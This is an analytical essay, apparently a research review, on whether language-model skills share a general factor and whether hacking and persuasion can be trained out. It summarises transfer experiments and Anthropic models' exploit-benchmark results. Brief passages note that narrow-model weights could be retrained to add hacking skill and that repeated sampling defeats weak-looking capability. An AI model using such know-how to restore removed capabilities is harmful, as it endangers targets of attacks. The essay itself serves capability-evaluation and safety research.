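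The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models were trained mostly to predict ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems at a range of language tasks, which looks more like the deep world.

A developer who wants to leave out a dangerous ability is much more likely to succeed in the contingent world, where a company could pay for training in accounting and customer service but not in hacking. In the deep world, every improvement in accounting would also improve hacking. The truth may well lie in between, and differ for hacking and persuasion.

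Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so Epoch AI examined what remained after removing the general factor. In its analysis, the first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models while being uncorrelated with the first. It had large positive weights on tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks. Its weights were large and negative on visual tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

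Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without separate investment. If the general factor were purely deep, the work on coding should have improved mathematics just as much. Epoch AI counts this as only slight evidence for the contingent reading, because the second component is barely larger than random data would be expected to produce.

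The split between agentic tasks and mathematics may not last either. In the data Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected up to May 2026, the second dimension separates competition mathematics and agentic web search from coding and handling long documents. This may be because developers' priorities changed or because the two analyses used different tests. A stable structure inside the models would be more likely to appear in both.

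Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest that the second dimension may partly reflect how much a model had practised the kind of task in a test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment on this, in which every model was given the same preparation before scoring: training on one example, then reinforcement learning on the test's other questions. The models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better after the preparation than before. This gives some support to both readings. Practice on a particular kind of task clearly affects the scores, which fits the contingent world, but models with equal practice rank more consistently, as one would expect in the deep one. Because both tests are mathematical, the result is little evidence about whether models that are better at mathematics are also better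 at manipulation.

Epoch AI thinks a better way to choose between the readings would be to find an unusual test that models had not been trained on and check whether it correlates with general capability. This is hard for outsiders because developers rarely disclose their training data. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close by adapting three tests from neuropsychology. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks. But one part, a test of abstract reasoning with pictures, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Neither correlation is precise with so few models, but the low one is some evidence that the general factor does not cover every ability.

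### Release date, size and shared training

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose two tests measure skills that have nothing in common except that both improve with time. If release date accounts for half of the variance on each test, their scores will correlate at 0.5. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on individual tests, so it could explain a good part of the correlation between them.

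Krakauer therefore subtracted the time trend from each test and repeated the analysis, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it reduced the factor's share of the tests' shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the result is statistically consistent with no reduction. Release date explains some of the general factor, but a large part remains.

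The remainder needn't be a single ability, because models released in the same month differ enormously in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was apparently a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests in that data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and the abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model had no such dominant factor and predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than existing size-based methods.

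Whether the common cause is an ability or model size matters in practice, because making a model bigger improves only the skills its training data cover. A developer who needs a bigger model therefore gets the dangerous skills too only if the data cover them. A huge model trained only on protein sequences, for example, would not learn to bargain with suppliers.

Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimise for the same well-known tests. Because the models in these studies were mostly trained in such similar ways, the results can't show what would happen under very different training. To learn whether a model can still program well when its developer leaves everything about breaking into computers out of its training, researchers would need to test models trained that way.

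Benchmarks may also lack construct validity, meaning they may not measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Kearns notes that questions may have leaked into the training data, answer keys may contain errors, and rewording a question can drastically change a model's result. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity. If two tests meant to measure different skills both reward familiarity with exam questions, their scores will correlate for that reason alone.

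### Dangerous abilities in the same statistics

None of Zhu's twelve tests is designed to measure persuasion, deception or hacking. The close correlation between their scores suggests that models with strong academic skills tend to have strong commercial skills, but it doesn't show whether these models also tend to have the abilities useful for gaining power.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to expose safety benchmarks on which a developer could show progress just by making its models more capable. They calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary capability tests. This component captured 70.8 percent of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its general capabilities score. They then checked how strongly results on various safety tests correlated with that score. Two popular measures of how well models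 satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with it at 0.79 and 0.62. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the two measures were about as close to general capability as an ordinary capability test.

One can apply the same calculation to a dangerous ability by replacing the safety test with a test of hacking or persuasion. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be uncorrelated with general capability, so plausible arguments about which skills are correlated aren't a good substitute for measurement.

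The benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected include CyberGym, which tests whether models can exploit weaknesses in real software. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on the general dimension, so models that are better in general also tend to be better at this form of hacking. On the second dimension, perhaps surprisingly, CyberGym is on the same side as competition mathematics and opposite several coding tests. The position of any single test is uncertain, however, because fewer than a quarter of the model and benchmark combinations had a published score and a statistical method estimated the rest.

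If hacking skill correlates strongly with general capability, a developer whose new model does much better on ordinary tests should expect it to be better at hacking too, and should check before releasing it. The correlation is much less useful for judging whether the developer could remove the hacking skill.

### Correlation across models and removal from one

Correlations across language models show which skills tend to occur together in the models that developers chose to build. Two skills can occur together every time without either depending on the other. For example, engine power and stereo quality probably correlate quite well across the cars on sale in a given year, because expensive cars have more of both, but removing the stereo doesn't make a car slower.

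The statistics can also miss a real dependence. Every new car has a working fuel pump, so the quality of the pump would hardly correlate with anything, although a car won't run without it. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* points out that a language model's ability similarly stays invisible if the benchmarks don't test it or if the models barely differ in it. Basic planning could be such an ability. If all the leading models were about equally good at it, it would not stand out in any factor analysis, yet removing it might ruin their performance on half the tests.

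Whether a skill can be removed depends on how a single model responds to changes in its training. Researchers can study this directly, for example by training a model on one domain and measuring how its performance changes in others.

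## Training on code and mathematics, and its effect on other skills

A transfer experiment changes what a model trains on, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and measures which other skills improve or decline. If training on programming also makes a model better at planning and strategy, a developer who only wants a model that can program will get those abilities too. If the training improves little besides programming, the developer has much more choice over which skills the model ends up with.

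Most of these experiments use code and mathematics because both are plentiful and a program can check the answers. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, researchers vary how much of that text is code. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in one domain and gets a reward for each answer that a program confirms is correct.

### How training on one task can change another

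A language model uses the same weights for many different tasks, so adjusting them for one task may affect the others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a standard approximation to estimate by how much. The loss on a task measures how badly the model does at it, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. To improve the model at task A, training moves the weights a small step, of size η, against A's gradient. The loss on another task, B, then changes by about:

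−η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the two tasks mostly need the same changes to the weights, it is positive, and training on A also improves performance on B. If it is zero, performance on B stays the same, and if it is negative, performance on B gets worse. The approximation holds for one small step and real training takes many, so it can't replace an experiment, but it explains why transfer comes in degrees and can be harmful.

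### Code in the pretraining text

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained six models with 470 million weights from scratch, each on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent of the text, and ordinary writing the rest. They tested the models on reasoning in plain language, knowledge of the world and writing short Python functions.

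Reasoning scores were highest when code made up 25 percent of the training text, but only 3.4 percent higher than with no code. (These are relative changes, so a score of 50 would rise to 51.7.) Reasoning held up until code reached 75 percent of the text, and training only on code lowered it by 18.3 percent compared with no code. World knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4 percent at 25 percent code and by 31 percent at 75 percent. Programming improved steadily with more code, and the model trained without any scored zero.

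The order of training also mattered. A model trained first on code and then mostly on ordinary text did 8.8 percent better on reasoning tasks than one trained on the same amount of text without code. Models with 2.8 billion weights showed the same general pattern, although the trade-off between programming and language tasks grew with model size.

These results are fairly encouraging for a developer who wants a system that can't program. At this scale, leaving code out of the training data kept the model from learning to program and reduced its reasoning performance by less than a tenth. Nobody has published the same experiment on a model close to the size of today's leading ones, which do much harder reasoning.

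Adding code to a fixed amount of training data leaves less room for ordinary text, so a decline in world knowledge could come from the missing text rather than the code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) separated these two effects in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models of 374 million weights, using five random starting points for each mixture. In one set of runs, code replaced ordinary text. In another, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the researchers added up to 132 billion tokens of code.

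In both sets, more code helped the models with arithmetic and with turning sentences into logical formulas. On a hard version of the formula task, the fitted line rises by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. More code also made the models worse at general knowledge and at some purely linguistic tasks, even when they had seen just as much ordinary text. Across many other tasks, Petty and colleagues found that code widened the spread of results and raised the best ones, but its effect on the average was not statistically significant.

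One of the tasks that suffered, a test of whether a model understands what a speaker implies, is relevant to persuasion. For example, if someone is asked "aren't you afraid?" and answers that sharks never attack anybody, the model has to tell whether they mean yes or no. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) suggests that code may instead help. In models with a billion weights, the share of code in the training data correlated at 0.51 with scores on a test of reasoning about social situations, and at −0.94 with scores on one test of physical common sense. But the study compared only nine data mixtures, and chance would produce a correlation as strong as 0.51 about one time in six. It is still unclear whether code helps or harms a model's understanding of people.

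Pretraining on other structured material can have equally specific effects. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026) trained small models on abstract, algorithm-generated data before training them on language. With as little as 1 percent of the tokens used for this warm-up, the models improved on questions that require a chain of steps, by up to 3.9 points on one test, but did not consistently improve at combining or comparing independent facts. The same data did not help when used after pretraining, so a developer who wants to control this kind of transfer may have to do so from the start.

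### Finding answers and copying them

After pretraining, a developer can teach a model mathematics by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

In these experiments, the model usually writes a group of answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong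 ones. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from problems the model already solves occasionally.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods directly. They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and a set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger model, and another learned by reinforcement, with only the final answers to check against. Neither trained on anything but mathematics. The scores are percentages:

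| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

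Both copies learned a lot of mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement improved at programming, and the one trained by imitation became much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 publicly available models, although those models also differed in other ways.

They attribute this to how much each method changes the original model. When they asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning shifted the ranking of only 14 tokens relative to the original. The model trained by imitation shifted 158, including many instances of "wait" and "hmm", which suit working through a hard problem but not a short email. The difference makes sense because reinforcement learning adjusts text the model already produces, while imitation pushes the model towards another model's wording, including habits unrelated to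 getting the right answer.

Imitation may do less harm if the solutions are long. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that training on long chains of reasoning brought consistent gains across a broad range of reasoning tasks, unlike training on short solutions. But some of the models in this comparison were trained with reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not come from length alone.

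The planning scores matter most for power-seeking, but they are hard to interpret. Training on mathematics by either method seems to have increased the score sixfold, but a base model often fails to give its answer in the form a test requires. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a base model that scored only 13 percent on a mathematics test, largely for this reason. Imitation raised the score to 55 percent, partly by teaching the format, and reinforcement then raised it to 65 percent. Some of the improvement on the planning test could well come from learning the format too. Even if all of it comes from better planning, answering short questions about plans is much easier than keeping a business going for a year.

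### Skills that needed their own training

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared training on mathematics with training on other domains. It introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, a model must predict a program's output or work out its input without running the program. The researchers took 3,000 problems from each domain and used two models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained a separate copy of each model on each domain, and another copy on all six.

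The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on problems from other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables without training on those domains. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three domains heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring the knowledge out, while for the others the models had to learn something new. Training in other domains also raised scores on easy programming tests much more than on harder ones, and it barely changed scores on a very hard test of abstract puzzles.

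The evidence that training brings out existing knowledge comes from letting models try a problem many times. On a mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-weight model with 64 attempts was as likely to solve a problem at least once as the version trained on all of Guru, so training had mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives where given a list of clues, the trained models solved problems that the originals rarely solved however many attempts they had. The larger trained model also kept its advantage in mathematics at every number of attempts, so bringing out existing knowledge does not fully explain the improvement even there.

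Training on harder problems can make a model more specialised. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a broad mix, its score on one competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent.

Finished models can also have very uneven skills. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model focused on mathematics, scored 47.5 percent on that competition, compared with 34.9 percent for the Guru model of the same size. On zebra puzzles, it scored 0.5 percent and the Guru model scored 45.2 percent. The puzzles give partial credit, so the mathematics model's near-zero score probably means that it often failed to give a usable answer, and it may understand the puzzles better than its score suggests.

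Which domains help each other also varies between experiments. Yang and colleagues trained much smaller models on the same six kinds of problem. Training on tables improved performance on simulation by 14.6 percentage points, although simulation had barely benefited from other domains in the Guru experiment. Training on mathematics improved it by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. It isn't safe to predict transfer from how similar two subjects seem, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

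### Longer tasks, negotiation and strategy

Most of these tests check short answers to questions. The abilities that matter for gaining power involve acting over a long time, often among people, and few experiments have tested whether training on code and mathematics improves them.

The models that ran vending machines in early 2025 mostly failed by losing track of their own operations, so the ability to keep track of many steps is a natural one to examine. *h1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on chains of school mathematics problems, in which a model must carry results from one problem to the next. This training improved reasoning outside mathematics and performance on tests that require following information through very long texts. It worked better than the same kind of training on single problems. The ability to keep track of a long calculation therefore seems to transfer to other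 tasks, even when a model learns it from school mathematics.

Two developers trained models as agents, which take actions and respond to the results, and reported conflicting results on whether training on code improves other skills. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 programming tasks, in which the model read and edited files, ran commands and earned rewards when its code passed tests. According to the report, this also improved the model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on only code and web search did not improve results on three other agent tests, which cover customer service and the use of outside tools, but that training on a wide range of artificial agent tasks did.

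The starting models, the amount of training and the tests all differed, so both results could be right for their own models. DeepSeek's result is more useful to a developer hoping to build a narrow system, because customer service involves dealing with people as well as following steps. But both developers were reporting on their own models, and neither experiment was designed to measure dangerous abilities.

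The closest experiment on negotiation tests whether training on it improves programming, rather than the reverse. *Stratagem* (2026) trains models by having them play simple games against themselves, including a negotiation game, and reports gains in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Training on negotiation alone produced a score of 78.2 percent on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, about the same as training on all the games. This suggests that negotiation and programming have something in common, at least in a game simple enough for a program to score. It doesn't show that training on programming improves negotiation, because transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other.

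*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on problems with checkable answers and training on open-ended chat requests, where a second model rates the quality of each response. Training on chat requests improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But when the reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, improvement at open-ended tasks soon stopped, whatever requests were used in training. Persuasion and bargaining resemble open-ended tasks because they also lack checkable answers. If the same pattern holds for them, rewarding correct mathematics and code would develop them only up to a point, while training a model to please its users could develop them much further. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

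### Choosing a skill profile

The experiments suggest that general habits of reasoning, such as working in steps and keeping track of intermediate results, transfer widely. Skills that depend on particular material transfer much less, as the results for logic puzzles and world knowledge show. Planning probably belongs more with the general habits, which would make it hard to remove without also making the model worse at programming. Negotiation and political strategy depend more on knowledge of people, so developers have a better chance of leaving them undeveloped.

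A developer can't rely only on the choice of reinforcement learning problems to limit a model's ability to seek power. The model learns about bargaining, fraud and politics in pretraining, and reinforcement learning on other subjects leaves most of that knowledge intact. A model that succeeds at a negotiation task once in 64 attempts looks weak on an ordinary test, but an attacker who can run it 64 times may need only one success.

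Adding a missing skill later may also take little training. In the Guru experiments, training on 3,000 problems produced meaningful gains in domains that other training had barely improved. Someone who obtained the weights of a narrow model could add a dangerous skill in the same way, provided they could score the model's attempts. Hacking is easy to score, since an attack either works or fails. Persuasion is slower and more expensive to train, because scoring it requires human subjects or a good simulation of them.

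The damage that imitation does to a model's other skills is not a useful way to keep the model narrow either. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, imitation made the model worse at following instructions and holding a conversation, which customers want, but raised its planning score as much as reinforcement learning did. A cautious developer would want training to improve the first two skills and weaken planning.

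Choosing the pretraining text gives more control, because it affects whether a skill forms at all. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) tested this with models whose pretraining differed in only 30 percent of the data. Adding examples of a task had a detectable effect on that task in only 14 of 27 cases, and the kinds of task that were easiest to teach were not the ones that helped most with code. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect of each change to the data, including on the skills it hopes to leave out. Leaving out all code prevents programming, but programming is one of the most valuable things these systems do, and few companies would give it up to avoid the hacking skill that may come with it.

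## Software engineering and hacking in Anthropic's Claude models

During 2026, Anthropic tried several ways of selling models that program well without selling equal skill at hacking. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skill during training, and avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks. Comparing these models comes close to an experiment on whether the two skills can be separated, although the models also differ in ways that Anthropic doesn't disclose.

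### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner didn't intend. To repair one, a programmer has to read the code, work out what it is supposed to do, notice where it could go wrong, and run it to confirm the flaw. An attacker with access to the code takes the same steps. Then the programmer rewrites the faulty part and checks that everything else still works, while the attacker builds an exploit, which uses the flaw to gain access or control.

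Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls the shared part vulnerability discovery and the attacker's part exploit development, and notes that an attack needs both. Exploit development can be much harder. Crashing a program proves that it has a flaw, but doesn't by itself give the attacker any control.

A developer might therefore hope to sell a model that can find flaws but not exploit them. The developer would lose some customers, because security professionals write exploits to test their employers' defences, but most programmers never need to write exploits.

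### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the model as far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at software engineering, reasoning and research as well as hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model for security.

Anthropic had run out of hacking tests that were hard enough for its models. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic tried from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in all ten attempts at each. Two harder benchmarks appeared shortly afterwards, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported how Anthropic's models did on them. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far it gets towards running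 arbitrary code. ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in a wider range of software.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Triggering a flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 74% | 83% |
| Flaws exploited within two hours (ExploitGym, of 898) | 15 | 157 |
| Flaws fully exploited (ExploitBench, of 41) | 0 | 21 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack (of 32) | 16 | 22 |

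The first row uses a corrected score for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic originally reported as 67 percent. The last row comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

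The institute noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It had also tested an early version of the model. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger, and completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that the early version had failed to complete.

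Mythos Preview also improved at programming, though apparently less than at hacking. Beren Millidge, who trains language models, compared the published scores in a blog post soon after the announcement. He saw huge gains in hacking, substantial gains on SWE-bench (which tests whether models can fix real bugs in software projects), and smaller gains in most other areas.

The table has a similar imbalance within hacking. Mythos Preview was only modestly better at triggering flaws, but exploited ten times as many on ExploitGym. Its skill need not have increased tenfold. Building an exploit takes a series of steps that all have to succeed, so a general improvement in reliability can look like a sudden new ability. If there are ten steps, a model that gets each one right 75 percent of the time will complete all ten about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰), while one that gets each right 90 percent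 of the time will complete them about 35 percent of the time (0.90¹⁰).

### General improvement or special training

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, it would probably be hard to build a model that programs well but can't hack.

Millidge suspects a different cause. He thinks Mythos Preview was probably the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, though he calls the idea highly speculative and has no inside information. He argues that attacks are easy to score and that there is an enormous amount of free software to practise them on. Anthropic also already had the equipment for training models to program, and it could turn the hacking exercises from its own safety tests into training tasks. Most importantly, he thinks that making a model bigger brings broad but modest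 gains, and that a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

If Millidge is right, a developer could more easily separate software engineering from hacking by leaving the hacking exercises out of training. The hacking skill would also be easier to copy. Millidge expected that others could bring existing open models to a similar level within a year, because they needed the exercises rather than a model as large as Mythos.

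Epoch AI's review combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The review doesn't examine how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so these organisations may have found more flaws because they spent far more on looking. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos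 Preview. In curl, which had been heavily checked, including by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

The models' ability to develop exploits jumped, but their ability to find vulnerabilities may not have. Special training on hacking could produce that pattern, but so could a general improvement in reliability, which has the largest effect on tasks with many steps. The models that Anthropic trained differently are better evidence of which explanation is right.

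### Opus 4.7 and an attempt to reduce the skill

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking capabilities, meaning to reduce them relative to the model's other abilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method.

The new model scored 10.9 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a hard version of the repair benchmark, according to *Two Red Bars*, a blog post about Anthropic's launch chart. On CyberGym, it scored 73.1 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for the older model, gentic.news reports. Higher scores were possible, since Mythos Preview had reached 83.1 percent. Programming had therefore improved considerably while the hacking skills CyberGym tests had not, as Anthropic intended.

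The attempt may not explain the result. Opus 4.7 also scored 4.4 points lower on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic presumably didn't intend this, so scores can fall between versions unintentionally. CyberGym is also a poor test of the more dangerous half of hacking, because the model only has to trigger a flaw.

Results on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, suggest that Opus 4.7 had kept a good deal of hacking skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues gave Anthropic's models twelve contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview robbed all twelve, for a total of $35 million. On one of the contracts, Opus 4.7 was the only other model to succeed, and Opus 4.6 failed.

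The ten-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on CyberGym is weak evidence by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 was also well behind in general capability, so it would probably have scored lower without any special effort to limit its hacking ability. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, because Opus 4.7 was the better model overall but did no better on this test. However, that comparison rests on one benchmark, which Anthropic later stopped using because the best models score near its maximum.

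### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, trained without hacking tasks

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks, according to its July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The company says that Opus 5 still improved substantially at those tasks as it became more capable in general, and that it came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at exploiting them.

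Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block requests about hacking and biology, and Mythos 5 lacks some of them. Because the two are the same model, Fable 5's programming scores can stand in for those of Mythos 5.

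Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the figures needed to check the company's claim. If general ability determined hacking skill, Opus 5 should close about the same share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in hacking as in programming. The last column below shows that share, calculated as Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 divided by Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
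|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80%* | 93% |
| Long programming tasks (DeepSWE) | 59.0% | 68.8% | 69.7%* | 92% |
| Targets where the model found a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Full exploits in ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Full exploits in Firefox (250 attempts) | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
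| Full exploits of flaws the model found itself (OSS-Fuzz) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

*Score of Fable 5.

OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test with about 830 targets in open-source software, is the only one of these tests in which a model must find a flaw without a hint and then try to exploit it. In the Firefox test, the model starts from 50 groups of known crashes and tries to write a working exploit in a stripped-down version of the browser without its main defences. CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular built from real incidents, tests whether a model can carry out a whole operation and recover from its mistakes while simulated defenders watch the network.

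Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at programming and finding flaws, but it closed only a third to three quarters of the gap on the tests of exploits and whole operations. These results support Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is weaker at hacking than its general ability would predict.

Anthropic reports that it did not deliberately train either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on hacking, yet Opus 4.8 produced 2 full exploits in ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99. This undermines Millidge's main reason for suspecting special training, which is that a sharp rise in one skill usually has a targeted cause. It also shows that leaving hacking exercises out of training does little to stop a model from gaining the skill. Opus 5 is much worse at developing exploits than Mythos 5 but far better than any Claude model that was public at the start of the year.

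### Why Opus 5 lags at exploits

On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7 percent of the targets, slightly fewer than Opus 5, but produced 12 full exploits to Opus 5's 4, according to figures Anthropic published with Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have avoided training Opus 5 on hacking, but that would not easily explain its remaining weakness, because the company attributes Mythos Preview's skill to general gains too. If neither model had special training, something else must account for the difference.

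Model size is one possible explanation for the separation between software engineering and hacking ability. Millidge guessed that Mythos Preview was among the first of a new generation of much larger models. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5 can't string exploits together as Mythos 5 can, partly because of the avoidance of hacking tasks, but he also thinks most practical tasks don't need the abilities of a Mythos-class model. If so, exploit development may be one of the few tasks that benefit from a larger model, and a company could get much of this separation just by selling a smaller one.

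Part of the gap may also come from the number of steps in a full exploit. In ExploitBench, which awards points for 16 stages on the way to a full exploit, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 points and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 when encouraged to keep trying. Opus 5's average was only about 6 percent lower, but it produced 25 percent fewer full exploits. Slightly lower reliability at each stage would have that effect even if Opus 5 had no particular weakness at hacking.

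If unreliability over many steps were the whole explanation, Opus 5 should also do worse in long attacks on networks, but the results are mixed. It did much worse than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench. But the AI Security Institute found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in its own simulations. Opus 5 completed the 32-step attack in eight of ten attempts. In a similar simulation with better basic security, it got as far as step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than either Mythos model.

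Only a proper transfer experiment, with and without hacking tasks, could settle how much of the gap comes from the training that Anthropic avoided.

Where Fable 5's programming scores stand in for Mythos 5's, some may be too low, because Fable 5's safeguards can interrupt ordinary work and hand it to Opus 4.8. That would make Opus 5 look closer to Mythos 5 than it is. ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and behaviour, avoids this problem because Anthropic tested Mythos 5 itself. After five sessions, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had each passed 93 percent of the hidden tests, and Opus 4.8 had passed 90 percent. The safeguards alone are therefore unlikely to explain why Opus 5 scores so close to Mythos 5 in programming.

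### Whether finding and exploiting can be separated

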